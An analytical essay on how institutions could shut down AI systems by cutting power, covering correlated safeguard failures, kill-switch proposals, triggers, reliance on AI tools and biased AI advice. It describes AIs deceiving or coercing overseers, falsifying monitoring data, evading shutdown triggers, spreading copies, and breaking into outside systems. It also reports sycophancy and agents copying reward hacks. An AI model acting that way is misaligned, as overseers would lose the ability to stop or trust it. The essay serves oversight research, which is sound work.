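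Utilities will soon be unable to cut off some data centers. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that an infrastructure-risk firm is tracking 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that are meant to generate most of their own power. Fuel suppliers would hold the leverage over these sites, but it would work slowly. When a small off-grid data center in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July, it ran on diesel.

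### Failures with a common cause

A power cut becomes relevant only after earlier measures have failed, and Colgan and colleagues describe four ways those measures could fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to, because the AI is operating on its own. The AI may have turned its operators' credentials and monitoring against them. Or people may not agree quickly enough that the AI is out of control.

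The white paper's most important argument is that a capable AI could cause all four of these problems, which would rarely coincide by chance. It could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, break into the computers that carry out the order, or supply false monitoring data so that nobody thinks anything is wrong.

Suppose monitoring, revoking the AI's access, shutting down the model, and shutting down the data center each fail in 10% of incidents. If the failures are unrelated, all four safeguards fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of incidents, or 1 in 10,000.

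Suppose that in 500 of those 10,000 incidents the AI is trying to defeat the safeguards, and each safeguard fails 80% of the time. In the other 9,500, each fails about 6.3% of the time. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time on average, so an auditor who checked them one by one would notice no difference. But all four now fail together in about 205 incidents, and the AI is resisting in nearly all of them.

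More safeguards of the same kind would not help much. A fifth one that the AI could defeat 80% of the time would reduce the 205 failures to 164, while one that failed only 10% of the time, whatever the AI did, would reduce them to about 20. A technician who can open a breaker by hand, acting on reports from hospitals that have been hacked rather than on the AI company's logs, may prevent more failures than several additional software safeguards.

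The same link changes the chance of completing all five steps from noticing a problem to opening the breakers, from 59% when the steps were unrelated to about 69% when failures are bunched together as above. But when the AI is resisting, each step succeeds only 20% of the time, and the chance of completing all five is about 1 in 3,000. A utility could do well in drills and ordinary accidents and still fail almost every time an AI resisted.

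The 80% figure assumes a very capable opponent, and experiments on persuasion offer some evidence of how realistic it is. Even if the true figure is much lower, multiplying the safeguards' separate failure probabilities is a mistake. If it were 50%, all four safeguards would still fail in about 32 of every 10,000 incidents.

### When the AI has spread

If an AI has copied itself to computers around the world, no single operator or utility can stop it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment may be ineffective once an AI has gained significant control over resources, so most of its advice is about what to do before then. It recommends that governments and developers agree on what counts as loss of control and how to detect it, and that they share information, including about where computing power is. It also recommends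 that developers write procedures for escalating a warning and rehearse them regularly, and that governments consider requiring companies to report risks and possible incidents.

Vermeer examined the remaining, drastic options, such as an electromagnetic pulse or a shutdown of the entire internet. In what he calls a preliminary analysis, he finds that all of them have serious limits and would do a lot of damage to everyone else. Without the internet, payments would stop, hospitals would lose contact with their suppliers, and the people organizing the response would struggle to reach one another. A pulse could destroy the electrical equipment needed for recovery.

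In the condition p × e × H > C, C becomes enormous while e stays doubtful, so leaders would need to be almost certain of a catastrophe before they acted. An AI would only have to leave them with some doubt to avoid a shutdown, even if it did not persuade them that it was harmless. Also, nobody has the authority to shut down the internet worldwide, so dozens of governments would have to reach the same conclusion at about the same time.

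Gruetzemacher argues that there is no point in planning a response to cases in which regaining control is impossible, so societies should invest now in resilience that limits what an AI could attack.

### Proposals for a kill switch

Several AI systems broke into other companies' computers in 2026, which brought the idea of a kill switch to Congress. *AI models are escaping their cages*, an article on California congressman Ted Lieu's website, describes how OpenAI's models used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet and hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own security tests and found three cases since April in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies. The models had internet access that a vendor should not have given them. The article calls both sets of incidents warning shots and argues for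 a kill switch.

Others considered the same events much less significant. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, put "gone rogue" in quotation marks when they mention the attack on Hugging Face. They consider claims of an imminent AI apocalypse spurious, and the reckless expansion of computing a bigger threat. These two informed readings differ even though the incident was over and people had had months to study it. Officials trying to agree within hours that an AI was out of control would have less to go on.

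Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would go further than a kill switch by creating a federal agency to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and pause the development of advanced AI. The bill has not become law. A pause would prevent new and more dangerous systems but would not by itself disconnect the cyber agent in the Brown example, which is only moderately capable and already running.

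In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down promptly and to consider whether doing so would disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The shutdown requirement would not have covered the Brown example either, because it applied only to models and modified copies that the developer controlled, and in that example the developer had licensed the model to somebody else.

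Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals on similar grounds, arguing that they settle who should decide to stop a system but not how anyone would carry out the decision. A proposal published by CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, has the same weakness. It calls for "Feeder Sovereignty", a legally governed authority over AI's access to electricity, and compares AI to a dog whose master is whoever feeds it. This would at least settle who may give the order, but cutting off grid power would not stop a data center with its own gas turbines.

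*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, describes the switch as a set of procedures for shutting systems down quickly, rather than a physical device. It notes that AI engineers have nothing like the emergency buttons found in factories. Companies can adopt and rehearse such procedures before any law passes, but a company that wrote its own could also drop them when they became expensive.

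### Triggers fixed in advance

An institution could decide beforehand what evidence will lead to a shutdown, then act when that evidence appears. This saves time and limits what an AI, a customer or a lobbyist can argue about, since the only remaining question is whether the condition has been met. The Energy Department's orders similarly tie the use of backup generators to a defined level of alert, so PJM needs no further permission on the day.

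Choosing the condition is harder for AI than for a power shortage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes borrowing "indications and warning", a method used by intelligence agencies. Analysts list the observable signs that would come before an event such as an invasion, then watch for them. For AI, a sign might be traffic to computers that a system has no reason to contact. Institutions would also have to choose between escalation that an authorized person approves and circuit breakers that act automatically, a contrast Gruetzemacher draws.

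Automatic triggers can also do damage. On July 22, data centers switched to their generators to protect themselves, but the combined effect endangered the grid. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, argues that policy has to address how data centers behave on the grid as well as what they cost. Policy would also have to address how a trigger that shut down many AI data centers at once would affect the grid.

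Even one false alarm a year could be too many for the utility in the earlier example, which should cut the power if the chance of real danger is above 2.5%. Suppose the AI has a 2% chance of getting out of control in any year, and a trigger catches 90% of such cases but also goes off by mistake once a year. Fewer than 2% of alarms would then be real, which is below the utility's threshold, so obeying the trigger would do more harm than good.

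The trigger would pay for itself only if it gave fewer than about seven false alarms in ten years. If managers using their own judgment would have caught half the real cases anyway, the limit falls to three or four. If managers would have caught none of them, but reliance on the data center tripled the cost of a shutdown to $600 million, the limit would be about two. A trigger therefore has to become more accurate as reliance grows to remain worth keeping, and an institution that tolerated false alarms when AI was new will come under pressure to turn the trigger off.

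An AI that knew the threshold could also evade the rule by staying just below it. In the Brown example, the firm's logs were false, so a trigger that relied on them would never have gone off. Signals from outside the firm, such as reports from hacked hospitals or the network carrier's own records, are harder to falsify. A criminal might instead set off the trigger on purpose to take a hospital's software offline.

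If the utility's managers can cancel the shutdown, the AI can again try to persuade them to do so. If nobody can cancel it, a faulty sensor could black out a data center for days. One way to reduce the problem is to disconnect the AI first and argue afterward. Without a network connection, the AI can't join the discussion about whether to reconnect it, and the people who want it back have to make the case.

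This works best with a measure that is cheap and easy to reverse. Suppose isolating the data center from outside networks for an hour costs $5 million and has a 40% chance of preventing the damage. It would be worth doing even if just one alarm in 800 were real. Staff could use the hour to check the evidence and decide whether to shut down the servers, while the hospitals that run software there found out whether their fallbacks worked.

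## How far do power grids, chip makers and supply chains run on AI?

An institution with leverage over an AI may also need that AI, which raises C, the cost of cutting it off. So far this is a small problem for the power grid and a growing one in chip design. Grid operators and nuclear plants mostly use large AI models to read documents and suggest what staff should check. At Nvidia, AI does work overnight that used to take a team of engineers most of a year.

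### Grid operators

PJM uses an AI tool, HyperQ, to review applications from companies that want to connect new power plants. It flags sections of documents that need a closer look and helps assess them (PJM, 2026). The first round drew 811 proposals, of which 715 qualified for study (PJM, *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle*, 2026). HyperQ doesn't control the flow of power, and staff could read the applications without it, though more slowly. PJM is still evaluating how much it helps.

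HyperQ comes from Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company that runs on Google Cloud and Google DeepMind technology, according to Power Magazine. Google also owns data centers on PJM's grid, so PJM gets software from a customer whose power it might one day have to cut. But the risk of losing HyperQ would be a weak reason to keep Google's power on, because a slower queue for new power plants would cause no immediate harm and Google could run the tool from another building.

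California's grid operator, the California ISO, uses AI closer to daily operations. Owners of power plants and transmission lines need the ISO's permission to take equipment out of service for maintenance. Salah Khuhro, an executive at the software supplier OATI, describes the work in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. More than 700 new requests arrive each day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. Staff used to look up past outages, type figures into the grid software and run the calculations themselves, according to Latitude Media. OATI's system, Genie, now analyzes more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night and flags anything unusual, and human reviewers make the final decision. Other parts of the system answer questions about procedures and monitor critical outages during the day.

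The California ISO could go back to manual reviews without Genie if it had five trained analysts to spare, since forty hours is a day's work for five people. At an invented rate of $100 an hour, that would cost $4,000 a day, far less than the $200 million shutdown in the earlier example. Genie runs entirely in OATI's own data centers, so it would keep running if OpenAI's or Google's services shut down. However, Khuhro's company sells Genie, and his figures measure its speed rather than its accuracy.

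Older machine-learning tools find patterns in past data, such as how temperature affects electricity demand. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes using them to make forecasts and give operators real-time recommendations. A grid operator can run such tools on its own computers, and they would keep working if every large language model were shut down.

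### Nuclear plants and their regulator

In 2024, the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California became the first in the United States to install generative AI on site. The tool helps workers search millions of pages of technical reports and regulations, according to The Markup (2025). Its maker, Atomic Canyon, has since launched an assistant for the whole US industry, after a six-month trial that included Constellation, which operates 21 reactors. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that the assistant finds documents using Atomic Canyon's own models, which anyone can download. Without the assistant, engineers would spend longer searching, but the reactors would run as before.

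The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can order a US reactor to shut down, depends more directly on an outside AI company. Its internal chatbot, SimplifAI, uses an OpenAI model to answer questions based on the agency's documents, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). In *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, NRC branch chief Tony Nakanishi explains how SimplifAI helps review requests to run a reactor at higher output. Each review covers about 120 technical areas. SimplifAI summarizes the application, checks that nothing is missing, and sorts the sections into three groups under the agency's rules for how deeply to review each issue.

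The NRC insists that people make the judgments, and people could do the sorting too. But the agency may face more pressure to use AI because applicants also have it. In a government demonstration, an AI tool wrote a 208-page chapter of a license application in about a day, which would typically take a team four to six weeks, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). If applications can be written that quickly, the NRC may receive more of them than its staff can read without AI.

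### Chip companies and their suppliers

Whenever Nvidia moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw up to 3,000 small standard circuits that its engineers build chips from. This used to take eight people about ten months. A program that learns by trial and error now does it overnight on a single chip, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* reports. The program is NVCell, according to Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI*. Nvidia built it, so no AI company could take it away.

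Nvidia also relies on AI that it doesn't own. It says more than 10,000 of its employees use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and that it lets the agents read its production systems but not change them. Nvidia (2026) also says it is the first customer to use an agent from Cadence, a design-software company, to check its chip designs autonomously. But Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, says AI is still a long way from designing a chip without people. The best AI agent scored only 16.6% on a deliberately hard chip-design test, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*.

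Companies in Nvidia's supply chain are adopting similar tools. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens all sell AI agents for chip design, but the agents still depend on older design programs (Downing, 2026, *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*). TSMC previewed its own AI design kit in November, according to *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit* (Shilov, 2026). ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral in 2025 and planned to explore using Mistral's models in its own products and operations. Foxconn, which assembles electronics, is building an agent that turns factory sensor data into action plans.

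Nvidia could stop selling chips to OpenAI without losing Codex, at least at first, because OpenAI's installed chips would keep running. OpenAI might cut Nvidia off in return, but Nvidia could switch to another company's model or its own open models. Losing sales would probably be a bigger obstacle for Nvidia, since OpenAI has committed to deploying more than 10 gigawatts of its systems.

| Tool and user | What the AI does | Who supplies the model | What losing it would mean |
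|---|---|---|---|
| HyperQ, PJM | Advises | Google | Slower reviews of new power plants |
| Genie, California ISO | Advises and monitors | OATI, in its own data centers | Up to 40 more hours of analysts' work a day |
| Neutron, Diablo Canyon | Finds documents | Atomic Canyon, on site | Slower searches |
| SimplifAI, NRC | Summarizes and sorts | OpenAI | Slower license reviews |
| NVCell, Nvidia | Designs circuits | Nvidia | About 80 months of one engineer's work per new process |
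| Codex, Nvidia | Writes code and carries out tasks | OpenAI | Slower work until Nvidia switches models |

If a government shut down the leading AI companies' models, SimplifAI and Codex would stop, and HyperQ might. The leverage holders could still act, because they don't need any of the six to open a breaker or refuse to ship a chip. Most of the harm from a shutdown would come from their customers' reliance on AI. Those customers include the hospitals in the earlier example and the Pentagon, which came to rely on Anthropic's Claude.

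### How a convenience becomes a necessity

Delegation alone does not mean people have lost control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out in their failure-mode analysis that people may still have the right to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions able to change the arrangement. The replacement will probably disappear first, because it can be lost without anyone deciding to give it up.

An institution can lose the ability to work without AI by not replacing people who leave. NRC's *How We Are Using SI* (the agency now calls AI "super intelligence", under an executive order) says SimplifAI captures institutional knowledge to reduce the risks of losing staff. That is sensible, but if only the tool holds the experts' knowledge, the agency would lose that knowledge along with the tool. At Nvidia, junior designers can take their questions to an in-house AI model instead of a senior engineer.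 The California ISO is a counterexample so far. It hired 60 people in 2025 and has low turnover, according to Mainzer's *ISO 2025 Year in Review* (2025).

Institutions also rebuild their work around what a tool makes possible. Genie gives California's operators a live view of each area's spare capacity. They had no such view before, so they have no old method to go back to. Ordinary automation can have the same effect. According to a federal commissioner quoted by pv magazine (2025), software at MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, took 10 days to repeat a connection study that had taken nearly two years by hand, and it produced largely similar results. Once power companies plan around 10-day studies, going back to two-year studies would disrupt their construction schedules.

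Executives may push their staff to rely on AI faster than the staff would choose. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, heard that some managers were telling people to use less AI, he asked, "Are you insane?" He wanted AI to automate every task it could and told staff to keep using it even where it fell short, Fortune (2025) reported. Dally says some of Nvidia's AI-generated circuits are "totally bizarre" but 20% or 30% better than human designs. An engineer who had to take over from the AI would therefore have to work with circuits that no person would have designed.

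### The "enrichment paradox" model

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a mathematical model to ask when delegation destroys the skills needed to do without AI. H is people's skill, from 0 to 1. D is the share of the work they hand to AI, and K is the AI's ability relative to human experts. Two equations describe how H and D change over time:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

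dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn at a rate set by α, but only from work they still do themselves, and they learn slowly if they know almost nothing. The small number ε lets a complete beginner get started. The last term represents forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. In the second equation, delegation grows when the AI is better than the people, and grows faster when others are delegating too. People who delegate lose skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison, so they delegate more.

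Park and colleagues simulated 100 people following these rules, with some randomness. Average skill stayed above 0.80 as long as K was below 0.80. It fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. The drop was steepest at about K = 0.85, which they call K*. Paradoxically, a small improvement in the AI near this point can cause a large loss of human ability. With other settings, K* ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92.

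No one has observed the threshold K*, which Park and colleagues call a hypothesis. They fitted the skill equation to 102 average scores from international school mathematics tests in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. Most of those scores predate modern chatbots, and many other things affect how well children do in mathematics. They took the forgetting rates from four other findings. In one, the rate at which specialists detected precancerous growths during colonoscopies fell by 21% when they lost AI assistance after 12 weeks of using it. Each forgetting rate rests on a single measurement, so almost any model of fading skill would fit it.

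The paper predicts that a society that delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice to get it back, but this estimate says little about how fast a utility could retrain its staff. In the equations, recovery starts slowly and speeds up as people relearn. With the AI gone (D = 0) and ε at 0.01, climbing from no skill to half of full skill takes about 4.6/α. The school data put α at 0.013. If that is a yearly rate, the climb takes about 350 years, but a child who knew no mathematics would also need about 350 years to reach the halfway point. The paper is more useful on what shortens recovery. Recovery took 78 time units when institutions had kept almost no means of relearning, and 28 when they had kept more, for instance through training programs and apprenticeships.

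Park and colleagues also use the model to test a rule that people do 20% of tasks without AI. At K = 0.90, the rule raises skill from 0.159 to 0.305. They correctly describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but 0.305 is still well below 0.5, their threshold for resilience. People had to do 40% of tasks without AI to pass that threshold, which raised skill to 0.528. Park and colleagues estimate that work without AI is about 20% less productive, so one AI-free day in a five-day week would reduce output by about 4%, and two would reduce it by 8%.

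### Fallbacks and what they cost

Aviation offers some evidence that practice preserves skills. In research that Park and colleagues cite, airline pilots largely kept the hand-flying skills they still used, but 38% failed basic tests of situational awareness, which means knowing what the aircraft is doing and what comes next. US regulators recommend that pilots fly manually more often. This suggests that utility staff need to practice both opening a breaker and judging, without AI, whether an alarm is real.

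Companies have also fallen back on manual work in real emergencies. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening breakers remotely. The utilities sent workers to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and power was back within hours. In 2017, malware wiped out the computers of the shipping company Maersk. Its chairman later said that staff had handled about 80% of normal volume by hand during the ten days it took to rebuild the network. The company put its losses at up to $300 million. Neither case involved AI, but both show that people who still know how to do the work by hand can keep an essential service going, though doing so can be expensive.

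Practice drills without AI take little staff time where AI saves hours, and much more where it saves months. If the California ISO reviewed a full day's outage requests by hand once a month, it would use about 480 hours a year, or a quarter of one full-time job. It could hold these drills in its existing simulator, which has 18 operator consoles, and it already runs at least 30 weeks of training a year. Nvidia would need eight engineers for ten months to redraw its circuits by hand for each new manufacturing process, and the results would probably be worse.

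Keeping a second AI model is a cheaper option. Khuhro reports that EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, is exploring tools that run open models inside a utility's own building. Such a model would keep working if the utility cut the power to an AI company's data center. It would help much less if both models had the same fault, or if the government's order covered every copy.

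## Does taking advice from AI make people less willing to act against it?

An institution that could manage without an AI system may still leave it running because its advisers, which are also AI, gave it no reason to worry. This can happen through automation bias, which leads people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the adviser didn't warn them (an error of omission). The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes both errors among people using older automated systems, for instance in aviation, and reports that evidence of automation bias with generative AI has been accumulating.

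### The warning that never comes

Errors of omission are the bigger problem for physical leverage. If the utility's managers ask an AI security tool whether a customer's data center is dangerous and it wrongly answers no, they have at least considered the question and can ask for evidence. In the earlier example, such a report halved their estimate of the risk, from 10% to 5%, and cutting the power was still worthwhile.

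Now suppose the managers use AI only to forecast how much electricity the data center will need. Nobody asks the tool about danger and its output includes no warning, so they assume the same risk they would for any customer, perhaps 0.1%. With the same invented figures, cutting the power would prevent $8 million of expected damage and cost $200 million. In practice they would never do this calculation, because nothing would prompt them to.

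An adviser can leave out a danger without being misaligned. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four models 64 invented radiology cases. Each described a lump in the lung and a second, serious problem, such as trapped air pressing on the heart. When Shin asked for all important findings, the models reported the second problem almost every time. When he asked for a detailed work-up of the lump, OpenAI's GPT-4o reported the second problem in 8% of cases, and the best of the four, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, in 53%. When he told them to report only the lump, none of them mentioned the other problem.

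People make the same mistake. In an experiment that Shin cites, 83% of radiologists searching scans for lumps failed to report a gorilla picture that researchers had pasted in. The AI models did better with driving scenarios, where the hazards were more obvious, and one leading model in Shin's wider tests kept reporting dangers whatever the task. Most of the models are now old. But institutions still buy AI tools for narrow jobs, and a tool that forecasts demand could fail to report signs in the same records that someone had broken in.

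A second AI might catch what the first one leaves out. In Shin's test of this across 24 scenarios, a separate critic with open-ended instructions restored every missing finding. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI reviewers of clinical notes were worse at spotting what a note lacked than at checking what it contained. Five kinds of fix, including rewording the instructions and taking several votes, did not make them reliable enough to use. In an earlier study that the paper cites, physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients also did poorly, catching only about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the errors.

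Managers may also find an adviser's silence convenient. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. It also cites a review that found more automation-bias errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. If that holds for AI advisers, people will be slowest to question the silence of an adviser that has been right for years.

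### What officials and officers do with AI advice

Kahn and colleagues' own experiment tested for errors of commission. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft for a few seconds and decided from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

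On the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. Counting only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8% and 18%. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, which suggests they paid attention to its quality. It made little difference to them whether the adviser was a machine or a person.

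Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often, rejecting correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, though this may reflect confidence in their first answer as much as distrust of AI. On this evidence, training can make people less gullible without making them better at accepting good advice. But the task was very different from deciding whether to shut down an AI system. The cadets were students, the adviser was not a language model, and the design could not measure errors of omission.

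Serving officials may follow AI mainly when it agrees with them. In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment from 2023, Dutch police officers used a mock crime-prediction system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional judgment, and explaining the recommendations made no difference. Two other early experiments, in which people judged teachers' performance, also found no general automation bias. When other evidence contradicted a prediction, participants were no more likely to follow it if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from a person or an algorithm.

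These results make it less likely that officials would blindly obey an AI adviser, but they are only partly reassuring. A utility's managers would rather not lose a large customer. If they treat advice as the police officers did, they will readily accept a report that all is well and look for faults in advice to cut the power. The adviser could therefore make them less likely to cut the power even if both kinds of advice were equally accurate.

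People may also be less willing to overrule an AI when doing so takes effort. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct its mistakes if correcting them took extra work, or if they had a favorable view of AI. Overruling a reassuring report about a data center would take far more work than correcting a suggestion in the experiment, since it could mean calling lawyers, warning hospitals and explaining the loss to shareholders.

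### Flattering advisers

Language models tend to agree with the people they advise, which researchers call sycophancy. A chatbot might therefore strengthen its user's existing inclination. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of choice, including investing, forecasting share prices and giving money away. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot first.

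The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it, yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by an average of 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to drive people further apart. Talking to the chatbot also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. A more flattering version brought people together less, but it still did not leave them further apart than if they had decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect flattery, discount it, and learn from the remaining facts.

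This result is the best evidence against the idea that AI advice merely hardens people's existing views. Two managers at a utility, one inclined to keep the power on and the other to cut it, might move closer together after consulting a chatbot, though we can't tell from the result which of them would move more. The researchers asked the participants each question, so nobody could overlook it.

People can also trust AI advice without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) offered people a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT first, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But average donations were £25.80 after talking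 to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

The model gave different advice in conversation than when asked directly, which matters more for physical leverage than the donations do. When Maier and colleagues asked it directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested an average of about £37, almost the same as the human advisers. It endorsed the other person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged it. A model that would recommend a shutdown if asked directly might therefore suggest something milder to a manager who has already said that the customer is important. Managers could reduce this risk by asking for advice before stating their own preference.

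People can learn not to trust a bad adviser, but only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five tricky reasoning questions with an AI instructed to argue either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each question, the AIs arguing for the right answer persuaded them 67% of the time and those arguing for the wrong answer 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the AIs arguing for the wrong answer were at least as persuasive.

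Managers who decide whether to cut off an AI system would get very little feedback on their decisions. If they leave it on and nothing happens, they can't tell whether their AI adviser was right or they were lucky. If they cut it off, they may never learn what it would have done. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", which test whether an organization's staff depend on AI too much. A utility could run such drills with invented incidents, some dangerous and some harmless, and tell managers afterward when the adviser was wrong.

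There is some evidence outside experiments that people hand decisions over to AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over decisions that depend on their values. Some users asked permission for everyday choices. Others sent messages Claude had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

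Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and problems were concentrated in areas such as relationships and health. But among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers could not establish why. Users also rated these conversations more positively than average. That differs from Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people liked the extra-flattering chatbot less, perhaps because people enjoy being relieved of a decision more than being praised for one. The conversations came from consumers, so they are weak evidence about a ministry or a utility, where several people usually share a decision and someone is accountable for it.

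### AI advisers as a safeguard

AI advice could also make people quicker to use physical leverage. A good AI adviser could read the computer logs that Dominion's managers struggled to judge, compare them with reports from the companies under attack, and explain in plain language what was happening. Managers would then be better able to tell a real danger from a false alarm. The adviser could also find out which hospitals use the data center and help them prepare their fallbacks, so that a shutdown would do less harm.

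A critic of gradual disempowerment, replying to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people will train AI systems to give advice and will ask them where a new way of running a company or government would lead. If the answer is that people would lose control, they will choose something else. Shareholders, board members and politicians will ask even if they are purely selfish, because they want to keep their power. Some institutions might deceive their own leaders, but people elsewhere would still have honest advisers and could respond through the courts or at elections. The critic finds it hard to believe that very powerful people would never seek advice until they had already been deluded. Davidson relies on truthful AI advisers for similar reasons.

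Defenders of the theory reply that competition leaves leaders less freedom than this objection assumes, and that it already pushes companies to let AI make decisions. An AI adviser might also recognize that a government needs drastic reform but refuse to help because its developers trained it to stay within the law.

The critic's argument is strongest when the people asking the AI for advice are also the ones in danger. A board that might lose control of its company has a strong reason to ask its AI adviser about that risk. A utility's managers have less reason to ask about a customer's AI that is attacking hospitals in another state, because their control of the utility is not at risk. They might ask only if a law or standing procedure required it.

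In a simple version of such a procedure, the utility could ask its adviser once a week what evidence there is for disconnecting each large data center, and require an answer even if it is "none". An adviser that left out a danger would then be giving a false answer, which an auditor could check later. Shin's results suggest that the question should be open-ended, since the models omitted much less when he asked for everything important.

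For this to work, the adviser must be aligned, meaning that it reports danger honestly even when it comes from AI. It must also be independent of the system it judges. If the utility's security tool runs on the same model as the suspicious agent in the data center, the two may share a flaw, and an attacker who can fool one can probably fool the other. If the tool's supplier also owns the data center, the supplier has a financial reason to make the tool less sensitive.

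Finally, managers must take a system's output seriously. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Whether several advisers would be independent

Consulting several AI advisers reduces reliance on any one of them, but they can all miss the same danger, just as the safeguards against a resisting AI can fail together. If each adviser misses 20% of real dangers, and half of those misses come from a blind spot they all share, about 10% of dangers will get past all three advisers in a group of three, and about 10% would still get past a hundred of the same kind.

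Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, warn of a "monoculture of advice" if many people consult the same or similar systems. Each person might make better decisions, while society as a whole becomes more likely to make one large mistake. They say this risk depends partly on how many companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are, and how often people act on the advice. They also stress that most studies measure whether people use AI or say they would, so nobody yet knows how often people let it decide something important.

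Physical leverage could fail if many institutions are wrong together. If a utility, its regulator and the data center's owner all consult similar models, they may share a blind spot even though they look like separate checks. Conlon and Schwardmann found that advice can bring people's choices closer together. That also removes some of the disagreement that might have exposed a mistake.

Even advisers that start out independent may not stay so if they can see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Most of the agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. Their instructions forbade this. In one set of experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did so after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.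 When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them in the team's records still cheated.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Honest warnings reduced cheating in some settings. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after a second. But once the system had accepted a cheat, most agents cheated despite a warning.

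This applies only partly to advisers. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A cheat is also more useful to copy than another adviser's mistaken opinion that a data center is safe, because it works for passing a test. The habit of cheating also carried over little to new problems. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents with no such history. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and, as a good safety adviser should, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

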